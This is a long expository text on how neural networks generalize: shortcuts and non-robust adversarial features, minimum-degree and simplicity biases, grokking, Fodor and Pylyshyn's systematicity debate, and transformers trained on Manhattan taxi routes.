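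The same feature can be a shortcut in one task and legitimate in another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. A model that uses the background takes a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task is to classify by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's features are the shortcut. The paper adds that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because its strength doesn't determine whether the feature is relevant.

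Other definitions are in use, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the field still has no agreed formal one. Under a causal definition, a model takes a shortcut when it uses a feature whose link to the label is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. A model could predict one from the other for centuries. Geirhos and colleagues' definition would count that as a shortcut only if we cared about cases where the link breaks.

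### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. For example, a change invisible to people made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many such errors come from patterns that really predict the labels. Researchers had previously tended to regard these errors as aberrations, caused for instance by chance patterns in the training set.

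They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, and scale it to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

A useful feature is *robust* if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst change δ to the input from a permitted set of small changes. Otherwise it is *non-robust*. Ordinary training does not favor robust features, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

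To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classifying new images, the team built a training set in which almost nothing else was useful:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They took each training image, say of a dog, and picked a target class at random, say "cat".
3. They altered the image slightly so that the classifier labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
4. They gave it the label "cat" and added it to a new training set, which to a person looked mislabelled.
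5. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their original labels.

A second version replaced the random choice with a fixed one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
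|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later analysis found that a small part of the random version's accuracy may come from traces of visible features, but in the fixed version visible features point to the wrong class. So the classifiers must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds in ordinary photographs.

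So a model that relies on these features is not overfitting. It is right by the standard of the process, since it predicts the labels of new photographs from the same source. But it labels an altered picture of a dog "cat", which is wrong by what people mean by the word and by what the developers wanted. The same model, with the same parameters, counts as using a shortcut only if altered pictures are among the inputs that matter. Ilyas and colleagues similarly call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people choose the notion of similarity that makes the two pictures count as the same.

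This result has limits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. These bugs are closer to mere mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are. It reasons that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Even if they are less useful than ordinary features, they still predicted the labels in the experiment.

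In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether we should want models to use the patterns that adversarial images exploit. He compares these patterns to lens flare, which carries real information about where the light sources are but is produced partly by the camera. Whether lens flare counts as an unwanted artifact depends on what the picture is for. Buckner also says that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image really depicts. That seems right for images that a computer generates from nothing, but less so for a retouched photograph of a dog, because the camera was still pointed at a dog.

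### What the task-setter has to specify

"Correct" has no definite meaning on new inputs until someone specifies which inputs the rule has to cover. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them. No rule can work for every possible change in where the inputs come from, and even a "natural" change could mean photographs from another city or another continent.

The task-setter also has to say what determines the answer on those inputs, without referring to the training labels. For addition, a written procedure that works for numbers of any length is enough. For "tiger cat", the task-setter needs a definition and a decision about whether it overrides the collected labels and common usage. Some inputs may have no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of testing an image classifier on white noise, which is out-of-distribution but has no intended solution.

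Finally, the specification has to state which changes to an input should leave the answer the same. For the stars and moons, these include moving or resizing the shape. For photographs, they might include a new background or an alteration too small to see. The task-setter may also require the model to reach its answer in a particular way, for instance by using the bird and not the water behind it. Correct answers alone don't guarantee that it does.

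Writing all this down settles which rule is correct, but it doesn't teach the network that rule. Nothing in the star-and-moon network's training pictures indicated that its makers wanted it to rely on shape.

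## What decides which fitting rule a network learns

The star-and-moon network learned location, although shape fitted its training pictures equally well. The reason must be its *inductive bias*, which is everything about the network and its training, other than the data, that favors one fitting rule over another.

A bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction makes some rules impossible to learn, as when a program that can only draw straight lines can never learn a curve. A preference leaves every rule available but makes some more likely to be learned. Restriction explains little about which rule a large neural network learns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones. Ordinary image networks fitted the random labels almost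 perfectly but inevitably failed on new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new images, even though they were also able to represent fitting rules that would have failed there.

The preference has several sources:

- Architecture, the layout of the network, which makes some functions easier to build than others.
- Input encoding, the choice of numbers that stand for each input.
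- Initialization, the parameter values from which training starts.
- The optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, including its learning rate (the size of each step).
- Regularization, any addition to training that discourages some solutions. A common kind is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step.
- Length of training, since a network can go on changing after it fits every example.

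Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer and the architecture each influence which rule a network learns. Many credit the optimizer, but *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites experiments in which networks picked at random from those that fit the examples behaved much like trained ones. This suggests that much of the preference comes from the architecture.

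### A product that a sum can imitate

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied tasks small enough that we can write down the competing rules. In one of them every input is +1 or −1 and the right answer is the product x₀x₁. Training covers every combination of inputs except those in which x₀ and x₁ are both −1. At least one of the two is therefore always +1, so

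$$(1-x_0)(1-x_1)=0, \quad\text{which multiplies out to}\quad x_0x_1 = x_0+x_1-1.$$

| x₀ | x₁ | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never shown) | +1 | −3 |

Mixtures of the two rules also fit. For any number α, the function (1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + αx₀x₁ matches every training example and gives 4α − 3 on the missing pair. A network that learned the product has α = 1, and one that learned the sum has α = 0.

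Abbe and colleagues predict that the network will learn the sum, because it has a lower degree than the product. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs, and the degree of each product is the number of inputs in it. To compare two fitting functions, they total the squared weights at each degree and, starting from the highest degree, choose the function with the smaller total at the first degree where the totals differ. At degree 2 the product has a total of 1 and the sum has a total of 0, so they choose the sum even though it has more terms. Exactly one fitting function is always chosen over all the others, and it is called the *minimum-degree interpolator*.

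They proved that a random-features model learns something close to this function. Such a model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so that training adjusts only the output weights aᵢ:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the wᵢ and bᵢ are random. The argument goes like this:

1. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent on squared error ends at the fitting function with the smallest total of squared output weights.
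2. With d inputs, each random feature contains only a little of any product of k inputs. The square of its coefficient is typically of order 1/dᵏ.
3. To produce such a product at full strength, the model therefore needs squared output weights that total about dᵏ.
4. When d is large, it is cheaper to replace a high-degree term by lower-degree terms wherever the training data allow it.

With 15 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the penalty is about 15² = 225 for the product x₀x₁ and about 15 + 15 + 1 = 31 for the sum. The theorem holds in the limit of many features and many inputs, for a target that depends on a fixed number of those inputs. It also requires a suitable σ. The preference is weaker with ReLU, a very common choice.

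Abbe and colleagues also proved the result for two kinds of linear network, but only in a simpler case, because linear networks can't multiply inputs. If an input is always +1 in training, the network can fit the data using either that input or a constant. When the initial parameters are small enough, it almost entirely ignores the input.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. The team trained them with 15 inputs, 13 irrelevant to the answer, and averaged the results over ten runs. The transformers learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1, with a weight near zero on the product x₀x₁. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers, learned mixtures that kept part of the product.

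The same preference can produce a wrong majority count. Suppose the task is to report the majority of three votes, each +1 or −1, and in training the first two voters never both vote −1. The minimum-degree rule that fits the training examples is (x₀ + x₁ + 2x₂ − x₀x₂ − x₁x₂)/2. If the first two vote −1 and the third votes +1, this rule gives +1, although the majority voted −1.

### Where minimum degree makes the wrong prediction

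Changing the permitted inputs can be enough to break the pattern. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, kept the product as the target but let each input be −1, 0 or 1. In training, at least one of the two relevant inputs was always 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 still fitted. Their transformer instead settled close to a rule of degree 4:

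$$\tfrac12\big[\,x_1(1-x_1)+x_2(1-x_2)+x_1x_2(1+x_1x_2)\,\big].$$

| Unseen pair | Product | Minimum degree | Degree-4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

So the transformer learned neither the intended rule nor the one of lowest degree. With a learning rate ten times smaller, its coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, though the product term looked likely to dominate. For random-features models, Pushkin and colleagues could restore the minimum-degree result by encoding the inputs as complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle instead of as integers. With two points, this encoding gives +1 and −1.

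How a transformer handles position also affects which rule it learns. In most language models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues imposed this limit on their transformer, removed its explicit position information and trained it on x₀x₁ with x₀ always +1. It learned about 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁. When x₁ was always +1 instead, it learned almost exactly x₀, as minimum degree predicts.

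*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes a task on which a transformer learned the intended rule, contrary to the minimum-degree prediction. Each input is 20 digits, all 0s or 1s, and the answer is their logical AND, which is 1 only if every digit is 1. In training, half the examples were all 1s and half had a single 0 among the first 15 digits, so the last five digits were always 1. A minimum-degree rule ignores digits that never vary, because dropping them from a term lowers its degree without changing any training answer. Such a rule would miss a 0 among the last five digits, but the transformer got 100% of these cases right.

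Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how easily a transformer can compute each rule, which they measure by the length of the rule's program in a language modelled on the transformer's operations. One attention step can search the whole input for a 0. Skipping the last five digits would take extra operations and wouldn't fit the training examples any better. They report that the result does not hold for MLPs.

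Abbe and colleagues replied that the AND task is a boundary case because every input affects the answer. They saw something similar with a product of four inputs, one of which was always +1 in training. A transformer that received only those four inputs nearly recovered the full product. When they added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the minimum-degree rule instead. This is a reasonable answer for products, but it would be stronger if they had also added irrelevant inputs to the AND task.

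In *Making Transformers Logical* (2026), Ma, Gordon and colleagues tried to change which rule a transformer learns by changing its architecture. Attention weights determine how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. The team added a mask, a table of adjustable numbers that reduces attention between positions the task doesn't need to combine. For x₀x₁, the mask favored interaction between the first two positions. The team trained each version five times.

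| Version | Accuracy on seen inputs | Accuracy on the missing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100% | 0% |
| Same pattern placed in the initial attention parameters | 100% | 0% |
| Random mask | 100% | 0% |
| Task-specific mask | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary transformer scored 0%, but it didn't necessarily answer −3 on the missing pair, since any negative answer would presumably count as wrong. Its average squared error was 1.41. If all four pairs were equally common in the test, answering −3 on that pair would have given an average squared error of 4, while an error of 1.41 would correspond to an answer of about −1.4, or α ≈ 0.4, which is a mixture of the two rules.

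The second row of the table shows how a bias can disappear during training. Ma and colleagues started some transformers with the right attention pattern, but gradient descent changed the parameters that produced it, and the transformers learned the wrong rule. The mask kept the pattern in place, but to design it, Ma and colleagues had to know which inputs belong together. They acknowledge that this is in effect an oracle assumption, and that such knowledge is harder to get for ordinary language.

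### Simplicity and the language that measures it

Minimum degree is one way of making precise a much broader idea, that networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits. Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a general form in 1964. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the rule f. Before seeing any data, assign each rule a probability

$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}.$$

A rule whose program is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as probable. Examples then eliminate the rules that don't fit, and the remaining rule with the shortest program is still the most probable.

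There is evidence that neural networks have a preference of this general kind. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) cites studies going back to 2017, including work showing that even networks with random parameters are biased towards simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a direct link to Solomonoff's measure for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store their parameters at a fixed precision. For a complex function f, the smallest total parameter size that can compute f is proportional to K(f)/log₂K(f). If weight decay found the network with the smallest total parameter size that computes f, it would come close to finding the shortest program. But the theorem concerns only that network, and gradient descent may stop at another one.

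The main objection is that program length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in ours. The product task has the same ambiguity, because x₀x₁ is shorter to write than x₀ + x₁ − 1 but has a higher degree.

Defenders answer that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this argument but grants that, for a short record, we can always pick a language that favours any continuation we like. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) replies that this defence conflicts with the appeal to computable approximations, which defenders need because no program can compute K(f) in general. No such approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal method. In any case, long-run agreement concerns further data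 from the same source, so more examples of x₀x₁ wouldn't help if none of them contained the missing pair.

Sterkenburg and colleagues add that "simplicity" in this debate can describe either a class of rules or a single rule. Classical learning theory has a theorem that if a class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a rule from it that does well on enough training data will probably do well on new data from the same source. They know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single rule. So anyone who says that a network generalizes because it learned a simple rule is assuming that the task is simple by the same measure.

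One way to deal with the language problem is to measure simplicity relative to the network in question. Marty and colleagues did this in an experiment with handwritten digits. The network had to say whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The shape of the digit was the reliable clue. Its colour also tended to match the answer in training, but that link was weaker and could break elsewhere. They modelled the network as choosing the rule p with the lowest total cost in bits for N training examples:

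$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where L(p) is the cost of describing the rule and D(p) is the average extra cost per example of its imperfect predictions. To estimate L for colour, they shuffled the other features so that only colour was informative, trained networks on growing amounts of this data, and added up the excess loss until the networks had learned the rule. A simple rule, in this sense, is one that this kind of network learns from few examples.

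Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colour rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, and the shape rule takes 2,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The colour rule takes fewer bits in total until there are 4,750 examples, after which the shape rule takes fewer. Marty and colleagues' networks likewise relied on colour when data were scarce and on shape when they were plentiful, with a gradual change in between. Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

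More data helped here only because colour predicted the answer less accurately than shape on the training distribution. If colour had been equally accurate, D would have been the same for both rules, and the simpler rule would have kept its advantage at every N. More data can even do harm. In a second version, the images had small watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did but were harder to learn. With enough examples, the networks switched from using shape to using the watermarks, which would mislead them on images from a new source.

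### Grokking

Some networks change their rule long after they fit every training example. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Their tasks included modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations and tested them on the rest. In their best-known example, the network answered the training entries almost perfectly within a thousand training steps but took nearly a million to do the same on the others. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) notes that later researchers who looked inside such networks after the change found organized *Fourier circuits*. These represent numbers as waves, so that addition becomes something like turning a dial.

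The test entries came from the same table as the training entries. Grokking in this sense replaces memorization, a form of overfitting, with a rule that passes an ordinary held-out test. A shortcut already passes that test, so grokking doesn't show that longer training would replace one.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed an influential explanation in 2023. A circuit here is a part of the network that carries out one way of computing the answers, and they argued that two circuits compete:

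1. The memorizing circuit develops quickly, and the generalizing circuit develops slowly.
2. Once the network fits the examples, weight decay favors whichever circuit gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters.
3. Memorizing each further example requires larger parameters, while the generalizing circuit costs about the same however many examples there are.
4. With enough examples the generalizing circuit is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

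The account predicts that a network that has grokked will go back to memorizing if training continues on a small enough set of examples, and Varma and colleagues observed this. The account also fits earlier findings, reviewed in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), that stronger regularization of this kind makes grokking happen sooner. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested the related idea of a race between memorizing and generalizing, using their measured speeds to predict when grokking would occur. The prediction was roughly right, but five cases of grokking fell beyond the predicted limit.

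However, weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes an experiment that produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and concludes that there is still no unified explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which grokking can also happen without weight decay. In that model, whether and when grokking happens depends jointly on initialization, regularization, the strength of the useful signal and the number of examples relative to the number of input dimensions. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) found that the late improvement shrank as the researchers scaled up the network's output.

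The order of the training examples can determine whether a network generalizes or only memorizes. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compared two models with the same data, architecture, optimizer and settings. One received the examples in a structured order and began to generalize in its first pass through the data, with no memorizing phase. The other received them in random order, memorized them all, and showed no generalization within 5,000 passes. The paper doesn't present order as a universal explanation, since grokking also occurs when every training step uses all the examples at once.

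## What systematic generalization means

The intended rule is often a rule for combining parts. In the x₀x₁ task, for example, the pair missing from training was a new combination of familiar parts, and ordinary transformers got it wrong. Systematic generalization means handling such combinations correctly. Machine learning researchers took the idea from a 1980s dispute over whether the human mind could be a neural network.

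### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Abilities are *systematic* if having some of them goes with having certain others. A native speaker's ability to form sentences is systematic in this sense. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, their 1988 critique of the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that no native speaker knows how to say in English that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who relied on a phrase book, though, might memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary isn't systematic, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

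Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that this was true of thoughts as well as sentences, and of animals as well as people. It would be strange if we could teach an animal to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger than the square. From this they argued against networks as models of mind:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
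2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. It has an explanation if thoughts consist of parts. Both thoughts then contain the same representations of John, the girl and loving in different arrangements, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. In a connectionist network, representations have no parts of this kind. One unit might stand for John as the lover and another for John as the loved one, but nothing in the design relates the two units to each other.
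5. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

The complaint in step 4 is that a network could have one of the thoughts without the other just as easily as it could have both. In the terms used earlier for inductive bias, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a restriction that rules out unsystematic minds, and a preference for systematic ones would not have satisfied them.

The only role they left for networks was to implement a symbol system, as switching circuits do in a computer that manipulates symbols. The symbol system would then be the theory of thought, and the network would only explain how the brain runs it.

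### Replies to the argument

Several critics rejected step 4. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations. The best-known method is due to Paul Smolensky. Each word gets a list of numbers, and so does each role in the sentence. With invented numbers, let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiply every number for a word by every number for its role, and add up the resulting grids. Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" becomes

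$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry in the final grid belongs to John alone, but we can still identify the lover by adding the two numbers in each row and halving each sum. This gives (1, 2), which is John. "The girl loves John" uses the same four lists but produces a different grid.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that John's numbers aren't present in the final grid, so they can't cause anything, whereas a symbol is present whenever a formula contains it. They also said that Smolensky could just as easily have wired up a network with only one of the two thoughts. But as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later argued, symbol systems have the same weakness, because a grammar can allow "John loves the girl" and exclude "the girl loves John".

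Smolensky also doubted that parts keep the same meaning from one combination to the next. Comparing "can with coffee" to "can without coffee" gives a different representation of coffee than comparing "tree with coffee" to "tree without coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something different in each premise, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows, and nobody had said how similar the meanings would need to be for it to follow.

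David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, as stated, applies to every network, even one that implements a symbol system, which they accepted would be systematic. He also trained one network to compress sentences into lists of numbers, and another to turn the list for an active sentence into the list for its passive form. The second network succeeded on sentences outside its training set without first extracting the words from the list.

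Other critics questioned step 1. People struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited mental resources and pointed out that we easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts one clause inside another. That seems a fair answer for long sentences, but it is less convincing for reasoning. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. This doesn't affect the example of John and the girl, but it suggests that human thought is mostly, not perfectly, systematic, and a network with a strong preference could match that.

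Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks have weakened the case for symbols in the mind. They point to metalearning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems, and to language models that can combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in training. They concede that a gap remains. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They also report that a new architecture alone doesn't solve the problem, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still often fail to generalize systematically.

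### Length and compositionality

Length generalization, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call productivity, is the ability to handle inputs longer than any seen before. A program could have it without systematicity. It might handle "She knows that it's raining", "He believes that she knows that it's raining" and so on without limit, yet fail on "The girl loves John" after handling "John loves the girl". A language made up only of three-word sentences can test systematicity but not productivity. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on systematicity because everybody can understand both sentences about John and the girl, whereas productivity requires an idealization, since nobody can really understand sentences of unlimited length.

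Compositionality is a property of a language or system of representation, while systematicity is a property of whoever uses it. A language is compositional if the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. The meaning of the sentence about Uncle Arthur's cat depends on its parts in this way even if the owner of the phrase book can't work it out. The two properties are still closely linked, because understanding one sentence about John and the girl helps with the other only if "loves" contributes about the same meaning to both.

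Knowing the words in an idiom isn't enough to understand it. "The man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died, which doesn't follow from the usual meanings of "kicked" and "bucket". A model that always combined the usual meanings would be regular but would misread the sentence in an obituary, much as a child who adds "-ed" to every verb says "goed". Systematic generalization requires correct answers, so it can't mean applying the combining rule everywhere. The intended rule for English includes the exceptions.

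We can treat an idiom as a single part with its own meaning. Someone who has learned "kick the bucket" to mean "die" can understand "my uncle will kick the bucket" the first time she hears it. Someone who knows only the separate words can't, but that is a gap in her vocabulary. So a fair test of systematicity uses only combinations whose right answers follow from what the learner knows about the parts and the rule.

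Some apparent exceptions are regular. Fodor and Pylyshyn propose that "good" keeps the same meaning in "good book" and "good rest", even though a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed. On their account, a good X is one that answers to our interest in Xs, so we know something about a good flurg without knowing what a flurg is. Adjectives also differ in how they combine with nouns. A brown cow is brown and is a cow, but a fake gun isn't a gun. A learner who had met only adjectives like "brown" could reasonably conclude that an adjective never cancels its noun, a rule that fits every example so far but is wrong about "fake".

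### Hadley's three levels

The computer scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematic generalization, which differ in how new a combination has to be. His conference paper *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (Hadley, 1992) defined them by comparing the test sentences with the training sentences, and he developed them in a 1994 article.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence | What is new |
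|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. | The combination; each word has already appeared in its position |
| Quasi | Jane saw Tom. Mary saw Jane. Bob knows that Jane saw Mary. | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. | "Mary" and "Tom" keep their positions from simple sentences but now appear inside a longer one |
| Strong | John loves Mary. Mary loves John. John loves Sue. | Sue loves John. | "Sue" has never been a subject |

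Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", even though she has never heard "otter" used as a subject.

Hadley used the levels to reassess a network that Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained to work out who did what to whom. Its language had 2,000 possible sentences, built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs in active and passive forms. The network trained on 1,750 of them and interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. Hadley noted that each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so it would be missing from that position in training only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. This was extremely improbable if the researchers had chosen the test sentences at random, as seemed likely, so the result showed only weak systematicity.

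Ordinary statistical generalization means low error on new examples from the training distribution. A random test like this one measures it, and any new combinations in the test nearly always require only weak systematicity. To test strong systematicity, researchers must deliberately keep a word out of a position in the training sentences, which makes test sentences with the word in that position out-of-distribution.

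Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, conjecture that strong systematicity implies full length generalization. This depends on their definition, which requires a strongly systematic learner to also handle sentences inside other sentences. Hadley's 1992 definition doesn't require this, so a learner could meet it by handling only three-word sentences.

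### Behaviour and representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations inside the mind, but most machine learning tests measure only a model's answers. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is giving the right answers on new combinations, from representational systematicity, which is having internal states made of reusable parts.

A model may pass a test without systematic representations if the test allows some other method. For example, psychologists tested whether animals understand "same" and "different" by showing them a pair of matching shapes and asking which of two other pairs was like it. Some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were, without comparing relations. If a test rules out such methods, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that a model that passes has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues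 say researchers still need to look inside the model to confirm this. Finding no such representations would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too. The model may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and fail to use them. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found what looks like a failure to use them. They made up tasks from six modules, each of which is a full set of parameters θₘ for a small network. A task mixes the modules in proportions zₘ, and the mixture W determines the answer y to each input x:

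$$W=\sum_{m=1}^{6} z_m\theta_m,\qquad y=g(x,W).$$

A transformer received several inputs with their answers, all from one task, and had to predict the answer to one more input. The researchers kept some combinations of modules out of training. The transformer did fairly well on the combinations it had trained on and failed on the held-out ones. Yet a linear decoder, fitted only on the familiar combinations, could read the proportions zₘ from the transformer's activations on the held-out ones. The activations contained the information that identified the new task, but the transformer didn't turn it into correct answers.

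They then changed the architecture so that the transformer's output served only as a short code, which another trainable component used to build the small network that computed the answer. The training objective was still squared error on the answers. This version succeeded on the new combinations, but it failed completely on tasks that didn't consist of the six modules, where the plain transformer had modest success.

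A bottleneck of this sort isn't always enough. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports that networks with one learned to extract the right variables, but their later processing still used them poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The component that Kobayashi and colleagues added may have worked because it had the same form as the process that generated the tasks. Plain transformers sometimes succeed too. In *Attention as a hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues found that large enough ones could solve a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, even when it combined rules in ways that were absent from training.

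### A map of Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for systematic structure in transformers trained on taxi routes. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, northeast, east". The models had to predict the next turn and never saw a map. One dataset contained shortest paths, another shortest paths on a map with randomly altered distances, and a third random walks.

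All three models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new pairs of starting point and destination. But a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks where it is. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which columns are 1,000 discs high and play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

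A stricter test, called sequence compression, compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Every continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other, so the test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path model scored 0.10, the altered-distance model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

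The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map included streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Detours combine familiar streets into unfamiliar routes. Vafa and colleagues created detours by sometimes replacing each model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time at 75%.

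A model can give bad directions because it has no coherent map, as these results suggested, or because it has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kinds of model and found the second problem in the one trained on random walks. For each intersection, they estimated a pattern of activations that shows the taxi is there. To check that the model used these patterns, they replaced the one for the taxi's real position with the one for another intersection near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose a move that would have been right from the new position. When they used patterns for random intersections instead, it did so in 8%.

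| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered | Compression | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 0.52 | 63.1% |

The low figure for shortest paths is compatible with the results of Vafa and colleagues, who could read the current intersection correctly in 91% of examples from that model. Beckmann and colleagues counted intersections, whereas Vafa and colleagues scored examples, which gives busy intersections more weight because they appear in many examples.

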